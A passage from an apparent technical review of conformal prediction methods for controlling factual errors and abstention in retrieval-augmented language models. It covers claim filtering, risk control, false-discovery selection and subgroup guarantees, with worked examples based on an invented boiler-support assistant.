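| | TriviaQA | 63.0% | 51.4% | 28.2% | 93.8% |
| Fixed loop, GPT-4o mini | HotpotQA | 51.8% | 10.8% | 5.2% | 78.5% |
| | Natural Questions | 32.0% | 9.7% | 4.4% | 71.7% |
| | TriviaQA | 78.0% | 48.4% | 31.1% | 95.1% |

In most rows, raising the target from 90% to 95% removes a third or more of the remaining answers. The small calibration set is probably part of the reason. With 30 cases, the worst one sets the 95% threshold, so one badly scored claim can empty most answers. With 300 cases, the 95% threshold would be the 286th smallest score, and the 14 worst cases would have no effect on it.

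Coverage can be misleading: for GPT-4o mini on Natural Questions, it was 96.43% at the 95% target, but 90.30% of the answers were empty. A stricter target also did not make the remaining answers more reliable. The fully supported share of non-empty answers was 70.3% at the 80% target, 74.3% at 85% and 71.7% at 95%. Weighting every non-empty answer equally lowers the last figure to (0.9643 − 0.9030)/0.0970, or about 63%. Reliability did not improve because the claims with the highest scores were no better supported than the rest. As the target rose from 85% to 95%, the supported share of the remaining claims fell from 88.6% to 82.1%.

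The table does not show whether an agent is better than a fixed loop. Only Llama 3.1 8B appears in both studies, and with that model the agent kept more claims on HotpotQA and TriviaQA but fewer on Natural Questions. Rehman and Yeh did not design the studies as a comparison, and the two systems score claims differently.

### Measuring usefulness

In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, Chen and colleagues propose four measures that, unlike coverage, give no credit for empty answers:

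- The non-empty rate is the share of queries for which at least one claim survives.
- Non-vacuous factuality is the share of non-empty answers in which every surviving claim is supported, or P(S | N) in the formula above.
- Sufficient correctness is the share of answers that contain enough correct information to answer the query.
- Conditional sufficient correctness is the same share, but only among queries whose unfiltered answer already contained enough.

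Suppose a filter leaves 40 of 100 answers non-empty, and 36 of those are fully supported. Coverage is 96%, the non-empty rate is 40% and non-vacuous factuality is 90%. Suppose also that 80 of the unfiltered answers contained enough information, and 28 still do after filtering. Sufficient correctness is then 28%, and conditional sufficient correctness is 28/80, or 35%. The boiler answer that explains how to open the filling valve but not when to close it would pass the factuality measures but fail both sufficiency measures.

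Filtering cannot add information, so sufficient correctness after filtering equals its value before filtering times the conditional version (0.80 × 0.35 = 0.28). The conditional version therefore cannot be lower than the plain version unless the judge is inconsistent. Consistent with this, Chen and colleagues report that it matched or exceeded plain sufficient correctness in all their tests at α = 0.05. The gap was wider on MATH and Natural Questions, which suggests that more of the original answers there were already inadequate.

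At high targets, every scoring method tested kept few of the true claims, and many outputs were empty. Because the tests assumed a perfect retriever, an empty answer was always a failure. In a live system, the retriever may miss the relevant passage, and an empty answer may then be the best one available.

### Withholding a whole answer

Claim filtering is of little use when the answer is a single fact, since removing that fact leaves nothing. For such questions, the system can answer if a confidence score is at least τ, and otherwise reply that it does not know. The loss Lᵢ(τ) is 1 if the system answers query i incorrectly at threshold τ, and 0 otherwise. A withheld answer has a loss of zero, just as an empty answer counts as correct.

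Anastasios Angelopoulos, Stephen Bates and colleagues developed conformal risk control to limit the average of a loss like this one. Overman, Vallon and Bayati (2024), in *Aligning Model Properties via Conformal Risk Control*, give the rule for any loss that never exceeds a fixed number B. The threshold τ is the lowest value for which

(L₁(τ) + … + Lₙ(τ) + B) / (n+1) ≤ α.

The expected loss on a new query is then at most α. Emmenegger and colleagues use the same rule, with B = 1, to choose among whole answers. The rule requires exchangeable cases and a loss that never rises as the threshold becomes stricter. The loss must also be right-continuous in the threshold and at most α at the strictest setting.

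To see why the rule works, suppose the operator also knew the new query's loss and chose the lowest threshold at which all n+1 losses average at most α. The new query is equally likely to be any of the n+1 cases, so its expected loss at that threshold is at most α. In practice the operator does not know the new loss, so the rule assumes its largest possible value, B. This can only make the threshold stricter, and by the monotonicity condition, a stricter threshold cannot raise the loss.

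For answers that are either right or wrong, B is 1, and the rule permits at most (n+1)α − 1 wrong calibration answers at or above the threshold. This is the claim filter again, with each answer treated as a single claim. In an invented example, the boiler manufacturer calibrates on 999 questions with α = 0.10:

| Threshold | Answers given | Wrong answers | Wrong, as a share of all queries | Wrong, as a share of answers given |
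|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 720 | 150 | 15.0% | 20.8% |
| 0.6 | 560 | 99 | 9.9% | 17.7% |
| 0.7 | 420 | 46 | 4.6% | 11.0% |
| 0.8 | 300 | 17 | 1.7% | 5.7% |
| 0.9 | 80 | 7 | 0.7% | 8.8% |

The rule permits up to 99 wrong answers, so it selects 0.6 from these five thresholds. At that threshold, the assistant answers 56% of questions and gets 17.7% of those answers wrong. This is just under the earlier bound of 0.10/0.56, or 17.9%.

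### Agreement between repeated answers

Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, applied this rule to Gemini Pro, which answered questions without retrieval. Their confidence score measures agreement between repeated answers. The model gives its most likely answer, then ten more at a higher temperature, which makes the output more random. In one version of the score, the model rates how similar each of the ten is to the first answer, and the score is the number that match. In the other, the model receives all ten at once and estimates how many match. The score is the average of the possible counts, weighted by the probability the model gives each. This version needs only one extra query and can take any value between 0 and 10, but it requires the model's token probabilities.

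Calibration also needs a match function, which decides whether an answer agrees with the reference. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues checked several on 100 hand-labelled answers per dataset. On TriviaQA, whose answers are short, counting an answer as correct if it contained at least half of the reference's words produced no mistakes. On Temporal Sequences, a set of puzzles about when someone could have visited a place, the same rule produced 13 mistakes, because the model often wrote long explanations. For that dataset, they instead used Gemini's own similarity ratings with a cut-off of 7 out of 10, which produced 4 mistakes.

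A lenient match function, like a lenient judge, accepts some wrong answers as correct. A stricter cut-off never increases the number of wrong answers the function accepts, so conformal risk control can limit that number too. From the 100 checks, Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues conclude that the true error rate is, in expectation, at most 1 percentage point above the measured rate on TriviaQA and at most 5 points above it on Temporal Sequences.

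The table gives their results with the largest calibration sets, which had 800 questions for TriviaQA and 3,200 for Temporal Sequences. The last column follows from the two before it.

| Dataset | α | Score | Wrong, share of all queries | Answers withheld | Wrong, share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.10 | Expected matches | 7.1% | 65.3% | 20.5% |
| | 0.10 | Log-probability | 6.2% | 54.4% | 13.6% |
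| Temporal Sequences | 0.10 | Expected matches | 8.2% | 11.7% | 9.3% |
| | 0.10 | Log-probability | 8.4% | 21.9% | 10.8% |
| | 0.05 | Expected matches | 3.5% | 33.1% | 5.2% |
| | 0.05 | Log-probability | 3.8% | 61.4% | 9.8% |

All six error rates are within the target. On Temporal Sequences, the system answered far more often when it used agreement than when it used the probability the model gave to its own answer, which is a poor guide when answers are long. Agreement did worse on TriviaQA at this target, where the system withheld two thirds of its answers and about a fifth of the rest were wrong.

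When it used the plain count of matches, the calibrated system withheld every answer on TriviaQA at α = 0.10. The count has only 11 possible values, and even requiring all ten matches let through too many errors. So on roughly a tenth of the questions or more, Gemini must have given a wrong answer that all ten repetitions agreed with.

The correction for sample size matters most with small calibration sets. On TriviaQA with 20 calibration questions, the lowest threshold with a calibration error of at most 10% gave an error rate of 12.5% without the correction, compared with 6.4% for conformal risk control. With 10 or 15 questions and α = 0.05, conformal risk control withheld every answer, because 1/(n+1) is above 0.05.

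Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues also tested versions that should keep the error rate within α for 95% of calibration sets, rather than on average over them. The small-sample results for these versions are hard to reconcile with the stated formulas. With ten calibration questions and no errors, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is still 26%, so no threshold could meet a 10% target and the system should withhold every answer. In the reported Temporal Sequences results, however, one such version withheld only about 20% of answers.

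### Choosing the answer rate instead

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*, argue that the probability of answering wrongly is the wrong target. Anyone can see whether the system has answered, so it is more useful to know how likely an answer is to be correct once it has appeared. Their method starts from the answer rate. In it, α is the share of queries that the operator is willing to leave unanswered, not an error level. The threshold is the k-th smallest uncertainty score in the calibration set, with k = ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉, and the system answers a new query if its uncertainty is at or below that. By the ranking argument,

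1−α ≤ P(the system answers) ≤ 1−α + 1/(n+1).

The method controls only this probability. Setting the threshold requires no labels, and the guarantee would hold even for a model that is always wrong.

Xu and colleagues then use labels to derive a lower bound on accuracy:

P(correct | answered) ≥ [(1−β) / (1−α + 1/(n+1))] × c/n.

Here c is the number of calibration queries the model answered correctly, and 1−β is roughly the share of those with uncertainty at or below the threshold. Suppose n is 999, the operator wants the system to answer half of all queries, and the model answers 600 calibration queries correctly, 70% of them with uncertainty at or below the threshold. The bound is then (0.70/0.501) × (600/999), or about 84%, which is the accuracy among the calibration queries the system would answer.

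This bound treats the sample accuracy c/n as the true accuracy, with no margin for sampling error. If c/n is higher than the true accuracy by chance, the bound will be too high. The operator also cannot choose the bound's value. If it comes out at 60%, the operator can raise it only by answering fewer questions or using a better uncertainty score.

Xu and colleagues focus mostly on the score. They measure how strongly the layers thought to store factual knowledge change the model's internal representation of a query, how far those layers rotate it, and whether the result points in the direction typical of correct answers. A small classifier combines these signals with the model's token probabilities. With Gemma 3 4B, this score ranked a correct answer above an incorrect one 83% of the time on Natural Questions, against 80% for the best alternative. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite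 common misconceptions, the figures were 86% and 70%. Averaged over six datasets, 75.0% of the answers given were correct. Computing the score requires access to the model's internals, so it does not work with models available only through an API.

### Three different promises

Operators who say that they want an error rate below 10% may mean any of these:

- Few queries answered wrongly: P(answered and wrong) ≤ α.
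- Few errors among the answers given: P(wrong | answered) ≤ α.
- Few false claims among those kept: E[false claims kept / claims kept] ≤ α.

Conformal abstention limits the number of queries answered wrongly. That suits an operator concerned with the total number of mistakes, for instance because each one leads to a complaint. A user who acts on an answer cares more about the error rate among the answers given, which can be several times higher than the rate over all queries. A limit on the share of false claims makes sense for long reports that someone will check anyway, but it is much weaker than the claim filter's guarantee that an answer contains no false claims. If 10% of kept claims are false and the errors are independent, only 35% of ten-claim answers are free of errors.

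*When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026) reports the first two rates separately for a method that has no conformal guarantee and prompts a model to question itself before it answers. Across 11 models and 817 multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, one version of the method answered 87.6% of the questions. Compared with ordinary step-by-step prompting, it lowered the share of all questions answered wrongly by 4.22 percentage points and raised accuracy among the answers given by 2.87 points. Some of the drop in wrong answers came from answering fewer questions.

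### Limiting errors among the answers given

Conformal risk control does not directly apply to the error rate among answered queries, because that rate can rise as the threshold becomes stricter. In the boiler example, raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 removes 10 wrong answers but also 210 correct ones, so the error rate rises from 5.7% to 8.8%. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) makes the same point and gives a guarantee that holds only in the limit, as the calibration set grows.

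Wang, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *COIN*, instead compute an upper confidence limit on the error rate. Suppose that the system answers m calibration queries at some threshold and gets w of them wrong. The limit b is the error rate at which w or fewer mistakes would occur with probability only δ:

P(Binomial(m, b) ≤ w) = δ.

Statisticians call this the Clopper–Pearson bound. The operator then picks the most permissive threshold for which b is at most α. The aim is

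P( P(wrong | answered) ≤ α ) ≥ 1−δ,

where the outer probability is over calibration sets. Wang and colleagues assume that the cases are independent draws from one distribution, which is a stronger requirement than exchangeability.

With δ = 0.05, the limits in the boiler example are 21% at a threshold of 0.6, 14% at 0.7, 8% at 0.8 and 16% at 0.9. Only 0.8 meets a 10% target. At that threshold, the assistant answers 30% of questions, compared with 56% when the target applies to errors among all queries rather than errors among its answers.

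A limit that holds for one threshold may not hold for the best of several, because trying more thresholds gives more chances of a lucky result. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues point out that the operator can correct for this by dividing δ by the number of thresholds. With five thresholds, δ becomes 0.01 and the limit at 0.8 rises to 9.6%, which still passes. The operator can also start from a threshold fixed in advance, move to more permissive ones one at a time, and stop at the first that fails.

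Only answered calibration queries count towards m, so this approach needs more labels when the system answers rarely. Even with no mistakes, a 10% limit at 95% confidence requires 29 answered queries. At GPT-6 Luna's non-empty rate of 17.23%, getting 29 answers takes about 170 calibration queries.

The same idea can apply to the model that does the labelling. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) limits the error rate among the verdicts a system accepts from a language-model judge. Two thresholds determine whether the system accepts a verdict, retrieves evidence for another attempt or abstains.

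### Selecting answers from a batch

Gui, Jin and Ren (2024), in *Conformal Alignment*, select trustworthy outputs from a batch, for example from 500 draft X-ray reports that are waiting for a doctor. They control the false-discovery rate, which is the expected share of bad outputs among those selected:

FDR = E[ bad outputs selected / max(outputs selected, 1) ].

The method first trains a small model to predict whether an output is good, using labelled data separate from the calibration set. In the formula below, s is the predicted quality of a new output. Each new output gets a conformal p-value,

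p = (1 + number of bad calibration outputs that score at least s) / (n+1).

A small p-value for an output means that few bad outputs score as high as this one. Gui and colleagues set the cutoff with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most αk/m, and selects the outputs with the k smallest p-values.

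For example, suppose there are 99 calibration outputs and five new ones, with α = 0.10. The numbers of bad calibration outputs that score at least as high as each new output are 0, 2, 4, 9 and 30. The p-values are then 0.01, 0.03, 0.05, 0.10 and 0.31, and their limits are 0.02, 0.04, 0.06, 0.08 and 0.10. Only the first three p-values are within their limits, so the system releases those three outputs and sends the other two to a human.

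Gui and colleagues prove that the false-discovery rate is at most α if each new output is exchangeable with the calibration outputs, given the other new outputs. But because of the max(…, 1) in the definition, a batch with nothing selected counts as having no errors, just as an empty answer does. In a batch of one, the false-discovery rate is the probability that the system answers and is wrong, and the procedure reduces to the conformal risk control rule. A chatbot that handles each query separately therefore gains nothing by using this procedure instead of conformal risk control. In a large batch from which the system nearly always selects something, the rate is a good guide to the proportion of errors among the answers given.

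The method also requires a lot of labelled data. In their question-answering tests on TriviaQA and CoQA, Gui and colleagues used 70% of the labelled cases to tune and train the predictor and 30% for calibration. They counted an answer as correct if its wording overlapped modestly with the reference, so the guarantee applies to correctness by that fairly lenient standard. Wang and colleagues report that, on two text benchmarks and one with images, their fixed threshold kept more correct answers at the same permitted error rate. A fixed threshold is also quicker to apply to a stream of queries, because the system doesn't have to compare each one with the whole calibration set.

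*CiteGuard*, from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, applies false-discovery control to the claims in a RAG answer. It scores each claim against the evidence and converts the score into a p-value for the hypothesis that the claim is unsupported. It keeps the claims that pass, with their citations, and drops the rest. On FEVER and Natural Questions, 28% to 31% of the claims in ordinary RAG answers were unsupported. With α = 0.10, fewer than 10% of the accepted claims were unsupported, and the system kept 86% to 92% of the supported claims.

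That is far more than the claim filters in the table above kept, but the guarantee is easier to meet. If 70 of 100 claims are supported and the system keeps 63 of those, it can also keep seven unsupported claims and still have a false-discovery rate of 10%. If those seven are spread over many answers, a large share of the answers could contain an error.

Dependence between claims is a bigger concern here than for the claim filter, which treats a whole answer as one case. Claims from one answer tend to be right or wrong together, and the Benjamini–Hochberg guarantee does not hold under every kind of dependence. *CiteGuard* can instead use the stricter Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure, whose guarantee does hold under every kind of dependence. It divides α by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m, where m is the number of claims. For ten claims, this lowers α from 0.10 to 0.034, so the system keeps fewer claims. Neither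 procedure helps if the p-values are wrong, which can happen when long answers supply most of the calibration claims and live answers are short.

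## Long-tail queries and guarantees for subgroups

When a threshold meets its target overall but fails often for one kind of query, a change in the mix of queries can lower overall coverage. Suppose that 90% of the boiler manufacturer's queries concern current models and 10% concern discontinued ones. At a threshold of 0.70, the claim filter's coverage is 93% for current models and 63% for discontinued ones. Overall coverage is 0.9 × 0.93 + 0.1 × 0.63 = 0.90, which meets a 90% target. If a cold winter then raises the share of queries about discontinued models to half, overall coverage falls to 0.5 × 0.93 + 0.5 × 0.63 = 0.78, even though coverage for each kind of query is unchanged.

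A marginal guarantee only weakly limits such gaps. If a group makes up a share π of the queries, all the permitted failures could fall within it, so its coverage could be as low as 1 − α/π. With α = 0.10, a group that makes up a tenth of the queries could have zero coverage.

### Why rare subjects are harder

Many retrievers find the right passage less often when the subject is rare. *RPDR* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) measured this on PopQA and EntityQuestions, two sets of short factual questions about subjects on Wikipedia. It defined a subject as rare if its frequency was between 10 and 100, and common if it was above 10,000. The table gives the percentage of questions whose answer appeared in the top ten passages.

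| Retriever | PopQA, rare | PopQA, common | EntityQuestions, rare | EntityQuestions, common |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 (word matching) | 62.6 | 53.8 | 48.3 | 55.0 |
| Contriever (embeddings) | 52.3 | 80.0 | 42.9 | 57.3 |
| NV-Embed (embeddings) | 55.0 | 89.9 | 48.4 | 71.5 |
| RPDR (Contriever with extra training) | 74.5 | 81.3 | 54.6 | 62.7 |

On PopQA, BM25 did better on rare subjects than on common ones, so the difficulty with rare subjects comes mainly from embeddings. These can fail to distinguish names that differ only slightly, such as those of the popes John X and John XIX. Zhang and colleagues reduced the problem by training Contriever on generated questions about rare subjects, keeping only the questions that a second model could reconstruct from their embeddings.

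A passage filter cannot restore what the retriever missed. With NV-Embed and a pool of ten passages, the filter can therefore keep the answer for at most 55% of the questions about rare subjects in PopQA.

Some subjects are hard to find for reasons other than rarity. In *With Argus Eyes*, Taghavi, Modarressi and colleagues (2026) used one subject's Wikipedia paragraph to search for a related subject's paragraph among about 800 candidates. Contriever ranked the related paragraph in the top 50 only about 11% of the time, compared with 6% for a random order. These searches are harder than most user questions because the two paragraphs may share few words.

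The passage may also be missing from the document collection. *Salient Knowledge Pathways* (2026) tests a system that answers questions about pictures. Its accuracy was 74.3% for subjects whose Wikipedia pages get more than 10,000 views a month and 41.2% for those with fewer than 100. In 26% of 1,200 failures, the subject was missing from the collection, and in another 12% the retriever failed to find it. The paper does not split these failures by popularity, so they only partly explain the gap.

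When retrieval fails, the generator relies on its memory, which is also weaker for rare subjects. Models tend to confuse rare facts with better-known ones. Claim scores may also be unreliable, since a false claim about John XIX can closely match a retrieved passage about John X. If unsupported claims about rare subjects score higher than those about common ones, a threshold calibrated mostly on common subjects will accept too many of the rare-subject claims.

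### Biographies of little-known people

Cherian and colleagues tested this with 8,516 people sampled from Wikipedia. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote a short biography of each without retrieval, GPT-4o split the biographies into claims, and a language model checked the claims against Wikipedia passages. They used the number of views of each person's Wikipedia page in January 2023 as a stand-in for how often the person appears in training text, and sorted people into five bands, from under 100 views to a million or more.

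They allowed up to three false claims per biography, because a stricter standard would have left little to say about some people. In each of 200 runs, they calibrated on 5,890 biographies and tested on 2,500. With a single threshold, filtered biographies of less popular people, who are probably rare in the training text, were substantially less likely to meet the standard. They plot the failure rate for each popularity band but do not give the numbers.

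*Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* reports coverage for 2,000 of the same biographies, under the stricter rule that no false claim may survive. With a single threshold and an 80% target, coverage was 74% for people with low view counts and 85% for those with high view counts. The gap narrowed at higher targets, with coverage of 87% and 91% at the 90% target, and 94% and 95% at the 95% target.

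The narrowing is less reassuring than it looks, because coverage is bound to be similar across groups when most answers are empty. The filter kept about 2% of the claims at the 80% target and 1% at the higher targets. The biographies had 27 claims on average, so about half a claim per biography survived at the 80% target and a quarter of a claim at the higher targets.

These results may not carry over directly to RAG, because the generator did not use retrieved passages. The labels may also account for part of the gap. Little-known people probably have shorter Wikipedia pages, so the checker may have marked more true claims about them as unsupported.

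### A separate threshold for each group

The most direct remedy is to calibrate each group separately, a method known as Mondrian conformal prediction. The operator defines the groups in advance, using only information that will be available for a live query. For each group g, the operator runs the usual procedure on only that group's n_g calibration queries to get a threshold τ_g, which then applies to live queries in that group.

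Given that the new query belongs to group g, its score is exchangeable with the n_g calibration scores from that group. The ranking argument then applies within the group, so

P(every claim kept is supported | group g) ≥ 1−α.

For the boiler assistant, suppose this gives a threshold of 0.64 for current models and 0.88 for discontinued ones:

| | Current models | Discontinued models | Overall, 10% discontinued | Overall, 50% discontinued |
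|---|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold (0.70) | 93% | 63% | 90% | 78% |
| Separate thresholds (0.64 and 0.88) | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |

Owners of current models now see slightly more of each answer, while owners of discontinued models see less, and some get no answer.

Feng and colleagues used a separate threshold for each group in their RAG experiments, and factuality was close to the target in every medical group. Their groups were whole datasets, such as PopQA and HotpotQA, and the system knew which dataset each test question came from. An operator who wants to group queries by rarity has to estimate how rare each one is, for example by looking up its subject's page views or counting the documents that mention the subject.

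### When the mix of groups changes

If coverage is at least 1−α within every group, and behaviour within each group stays the same, then overall coverage is at least 1−α for any mix of the groups. The last column of the table illustrates this.

To prove this, let π′_g be the share of live queries that belong to group g. These shares can be anything that adds up to 1. By the law of total probability, live coverage is

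Σ π′_g · P(success | g) ≥ Σ π′_g · (1−α) = 1−α.

The proviso matters because P(success | g) must be the same in live use as in calibration. Within each group, live queries, retrieved passages and answers must therefore follow the same distribution as in calibration. The operator does not need to know the new group shares, or even that they have changed.

With a separate threshold for each group, the calibration set does not have to match the live mix of queries. If only 1% of queries concern discontinued models, a random sample of 500 would contain about five of them, too few for a finite threshold at a 90% target. The operator can instead collect several hundred such queries, as long as they are typical of the real questions about discontinued models. A single threshold for all queries depends on the mix, so oversampling would distort its guarantee.

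### Why the groups cannot shrink to single queries

Angelopoulos and colleagues proved that a useful guarantee for every single query is impossible for sets of answers, and this result carries over to the claim filter.

Some small clusters of queries are so rare that the calibration set almost certainly contains none of them. A claim c that the system makes in reply to such a cluster could be supported or unsupported with everything outside the cluster unchanged. The calibration data would look the same in both cases, so the filter must treat c the same way. For the guarantee to hold when c is unsupported, the filter must remove c with probability at least about 1−α, so it removes c just as often when c is supported. The same reasoning applies to every claim about every such cluster, which leaves the answers almost empty.

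A calibration set may contain hundreds of long-tail queries about little-known people but none about the person in the next query. So the operator can promise 90% coverage for queries about little-known people as a group, but not for queries about each person.

### Conditional conformal prediction

Between one threshold for everyone and one for each query, the operator can let the threshold vary with a few chosen features. Gibbs, Cherian and Candès developed this method, called conditional conformal prediction, and Cherian and colleagues adapted it to claim filtering. The threshold has the form

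τ(x) = β₁φ₁(x) + … + β_dφ_d(x),

where the features φ might be a constant, the subject's page views or a 0-or-1 marker for each group. Quantile regression estimates the coefficients β by minimising a lopsided penalty, the pinball loss. If a case has a score S and a fitted threshold τ, and r = S − τ, the loss is

(1−α)·r if r is positive, and α·|r| if r is negative.

With α = 0.10, the loss for a threshold that is too low is nine times the loss for one that is too high by the same amount. The best-fitting constant threshold is the 90th percentile of the scores.

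An ordinary fit to the calibration data would have no exact guarantee, so the method also includes the new query:

1. Guess a value S for the new answer's highest unsupported score, which is unknown.
2. Fit the coefficients to the n calibration scores and this guess.
3. Take as the cut-off the highest S that does not exceed the fitted threshold for the new query.

With a small random adjustment for scores exactly on the fitted threshold, the result satisfies

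E[ f(X) · (1{success} − (1−α)) ] = 0

for every function f that is a weighted sum of the features. Here 1{success} is 1 if the filtered answer meets the standard and 0 otherwise. If f is the constant 1, this is the marginal guarantee. If f marks the members of a group, coverage within that group is exactly 1−α. Groups can overlap, so one fit can cover both rare subjects and medical questions.

The proof assigns each of the n+1 cases a number η, which is 1−α if the case's score is above the fitted threshold, −α if it is below, and a value in between if it is exactly on the threshold. At the best fit, the sum of f(Xᵢ)ηᵢ over all n+1 cases is zero for every allowed f. Because the cases are exchangeable, every term in the sum has the same expected value, so the expected value of f(X)η for the new case is also zero. The difference 1{success} − (1−α) is α for a success and −(1−α) for a failure.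 Both values equal −η, which gives the guarantee.

For the biographies, Cherian and colleagues used a constant, the page views v, v² and v³ as features. They found accurate coverage in all five popularity bands. The method kept more claims about popular people and fewer about obscure ones than a single threshold did. Strictly, the guarantee does not cover the individual bands, because no cubic curve is 1 for people with fewer than 100 views and 0 for everyone else. An operator who needs a guarantee for that band should add a marker for it to the features.

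A timing test in *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* suggests that Feng and colleagues were too harsh in writing that the method "borders on impractical" because it needs a new fit for every query. Processing 500 biographies took about 1,644 seconds. Calibration took about 10 of those seconds, and nearly all the rest were spent sampling repeated answers to score the claims.

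The method also works outside language models, though a simpler one can do as well. *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* (2026) compares it with a closed-form correction for predictions about Alzheimer's disease. Across 68 combinations of settings, the two methods' coverage differed by 0.01 on average, but the simpler correction's intervals were up to 35% narrower for some clinical subgroups.

### Hard questions and sets of answers

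Ye, Pan and Li (2026), in *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling*, apply conditional conformal prediction to sets of sampled answers, counting a set as a success if it contains a correct answer. Their guarantee extends the result on group mix. For any allowed non-negative function f, coverage stays at or above 1−α when the probability of seeing each query x changes in proportion to f(x). The guarantee therefore covers gradual shifts in the live query mix along a feature such as difficulty, not only shifts between fixed groups.

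Their experiments divide questions by estimated difficulty, not rarity. On TriviaQA with a 75% target, they compared four rules:

| Rule | Overall coverage | Coverage in the worse of two groups | Average answers per set |
|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold | 74.9% | 56.7% | 1.08 |
| Learned threshold without the conformal correction | 74.7% | 74.0% | 1.22 |
| Conditional method, shortened sets | 72.7% | 65.2% | 1.03 |
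| Conditional method, full sets with a safety margin | 75.3% | 74.6% | 1.32 |

The third rule missed the overall target, probably because it cuts each set off after the best accepted answer, a step the theorem does not cover. The second rule has no guarantee but did almost as well as the fourth, so most of the gain on TriviaQA came from letting the threshold vary. The correction mattered more in a simulation with a 90% target, where coverage in the worst difficulty group was 57.4% with a single threshold, 84.3% with a learned threshold and 88.7% with the conditional method.

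On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the best version reached only 88.8% in the worst of five groups, against a 95% target. The threshold was a quadratic function of difficulty and had no group indicators, so the guarantee did not apply to each group individually.

### Stating a lower probability

For a rare subject, a strict threshold may remove nearly all of an answer. Cherian and colleagues' level-adaptive conformal prediction keeps more of the answer but states a lower probability that it is correct. In one example, GPT-3.5 Turbo explained how often people need a shingles vaccine. A filter with a 90% target removed almost the whole answer, while the adaptive method kept almost all of it with a stated probability of 63%.

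The method first learns a function α(x) that sets the error level for each query. On separate data, it finds the lowest error level at which enough claims survive, for example 70% of them, and fits a regression to predict that level from features of the query and answer. It then runs the conditional method with α(x) in place of α, which gives

E[ f(X) · (1{success} − (1−α(X))) ] = 0.

The features should include markers for ranges of the stated probability. Then, among answers with a stated probability between 70% and 75%, the share that are correct equals the average probability stated for them. Without such features, the stated probabilities can be unrelated to actual coverage, as happened in a simulation that used only a constant feature. Adding α(x) as a feature fixed this.

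On medical questions, the stated probabilities ranged from 50% to 85% and closely matched the measured rates. Most answers kept at least 70% of their claims.

*Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* objects that medicine and law need a fixed guarantee. The objection is strongest where users do not see the stated probability or do not act on it. If that probability is 63%, more than one answer in three may contain an error. Someone who will check the answer anyway may still prefer it to an empty one. In the paper's test on biographies, the adaptive method kept 26% of the claims, with coverage of 72% overall and 71% for people with low view counts.

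### Scores trained for the conditional threshold

A better score can keep more claims without weakening the guarantee. Cherian and colleagues combined four scores: agreement between repeated answers, the model's stated confidence, the probability it gave to the word "true", and the claim's position in the answer. They trained the weights on 1,421 medical questions so that the conditional filter would keep as many claims as possible. At a 90% target, the share of claims kept rose from 24% with agreement alone to 39% with the trained combination.

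Changing the weights also changes the threshold, so the training has to account for both. With d features, the fitted threshold normally matches the scores of d calibration cases exactly. A small change in the weights moves those d scores, and the resulting change in the threshold can be calculated with simple algebra. The training also replaces the yes-or-no decision on each claim with a smooth one, as Hittesdorf and colleagues do.

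Training that only had to preserve marginal coverage could keep more claims about common subjects by failing more often on rare ones. In a simulation, scores trained under a marginal constraint gave shorter intervals, but coverage was extremely poor where the data were noisiest. Training with the conditional method kept coverage close to the target everywhere.

### MACI and products of claim scores

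Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference (MACI) sets a separate threshold for each group and uses a different rule for keeping claims. It scores each claim by a weighted average of three language models' probability estimates. It then goes through the claims from most to least probable, keeping them as long as the product of their probabilities stays at or above the group's threshold.

For example, four claims with probabilities of 0.98, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.60 have running products of 0.98, 0.93, 0.84 and 0.50. With a threshold of 0.80, the filter keeps the first three. If the probabilities were exact and the claims independent, the product would be the chance that every kept claim is true. Neither condition holds, so MACI calibrates the threshold in each group. For each calibration answer, it records the lowest threshold that removes every false claim, then follows the usual conformal procedure.

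MACI also uses different weights for each group. It chooses them on separate data so that it accepts as few false claims as possible while still accepting most true ones.

On the biographies with a 90% target, MACI kept 25% of the claims, compared with 11% for the conditional method and 1% for a single threshold. Coverage was close to the target in nearly all groups. At the 80% target, however, MACI kept 36% of the claims about people with low view counts, compared with 51% for people with high view counts.

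MACI used stronger scores than the other two methods, which explains part of its lead. It still kept the most claims when all three used the same score, so the product rule seems to help too.

On ExpertQA, a set of questions written by specialists, the single threshold covered 91% and the conditional method 85%, whether the target was 80%, 90% or 95%. Coverage did not change with the target, which suggests tied scores, so the result may be due more to the scores than to the conditional method.

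### Thresholds that depend on the prompt

*Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* describes a method that needs no groups. It splits the calibration data in two. A small neural network trained on the first part learns to predict a suitable threshold from a prompt's embedding. The method then divides each score in the second part by the threshold predicted for its prompt, and calibrates a single cut-off on the results. A prompt that resembles difficult ones therefore gets a stricter threshold.

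The experiments used eight topics with 300 answers each, generated without retrieval. The table gives coverage for Gemma 3 12B at an 80% target. The last two methods were given each prompt's topic.

| Topic | One threshold | Prompt-dependent | One per topic | Conditional method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artworks | 65.1% | 81.2% | 80.0% | 81.8% |
| Events | 74.0% | 77.7% | 79.4% | 82.8% |
| Biographies | 75.4% | 79.8% | 79.7% | 82.5% |
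| Movies | 87.7% | 80.0% | 80.2% | 81.2% |
| Average distance from target, all eight topics | 6.5 points | 0.9 points | 0.5 points | 2.1 points |

The prompt-dependent method achieved this while removing about 81% of the correct claims, as the single threshold did, but it distributed the removals differently across topics. The share of claims removed rose from 81% to 89% for artworks and fell from 85% to 81% for movies.

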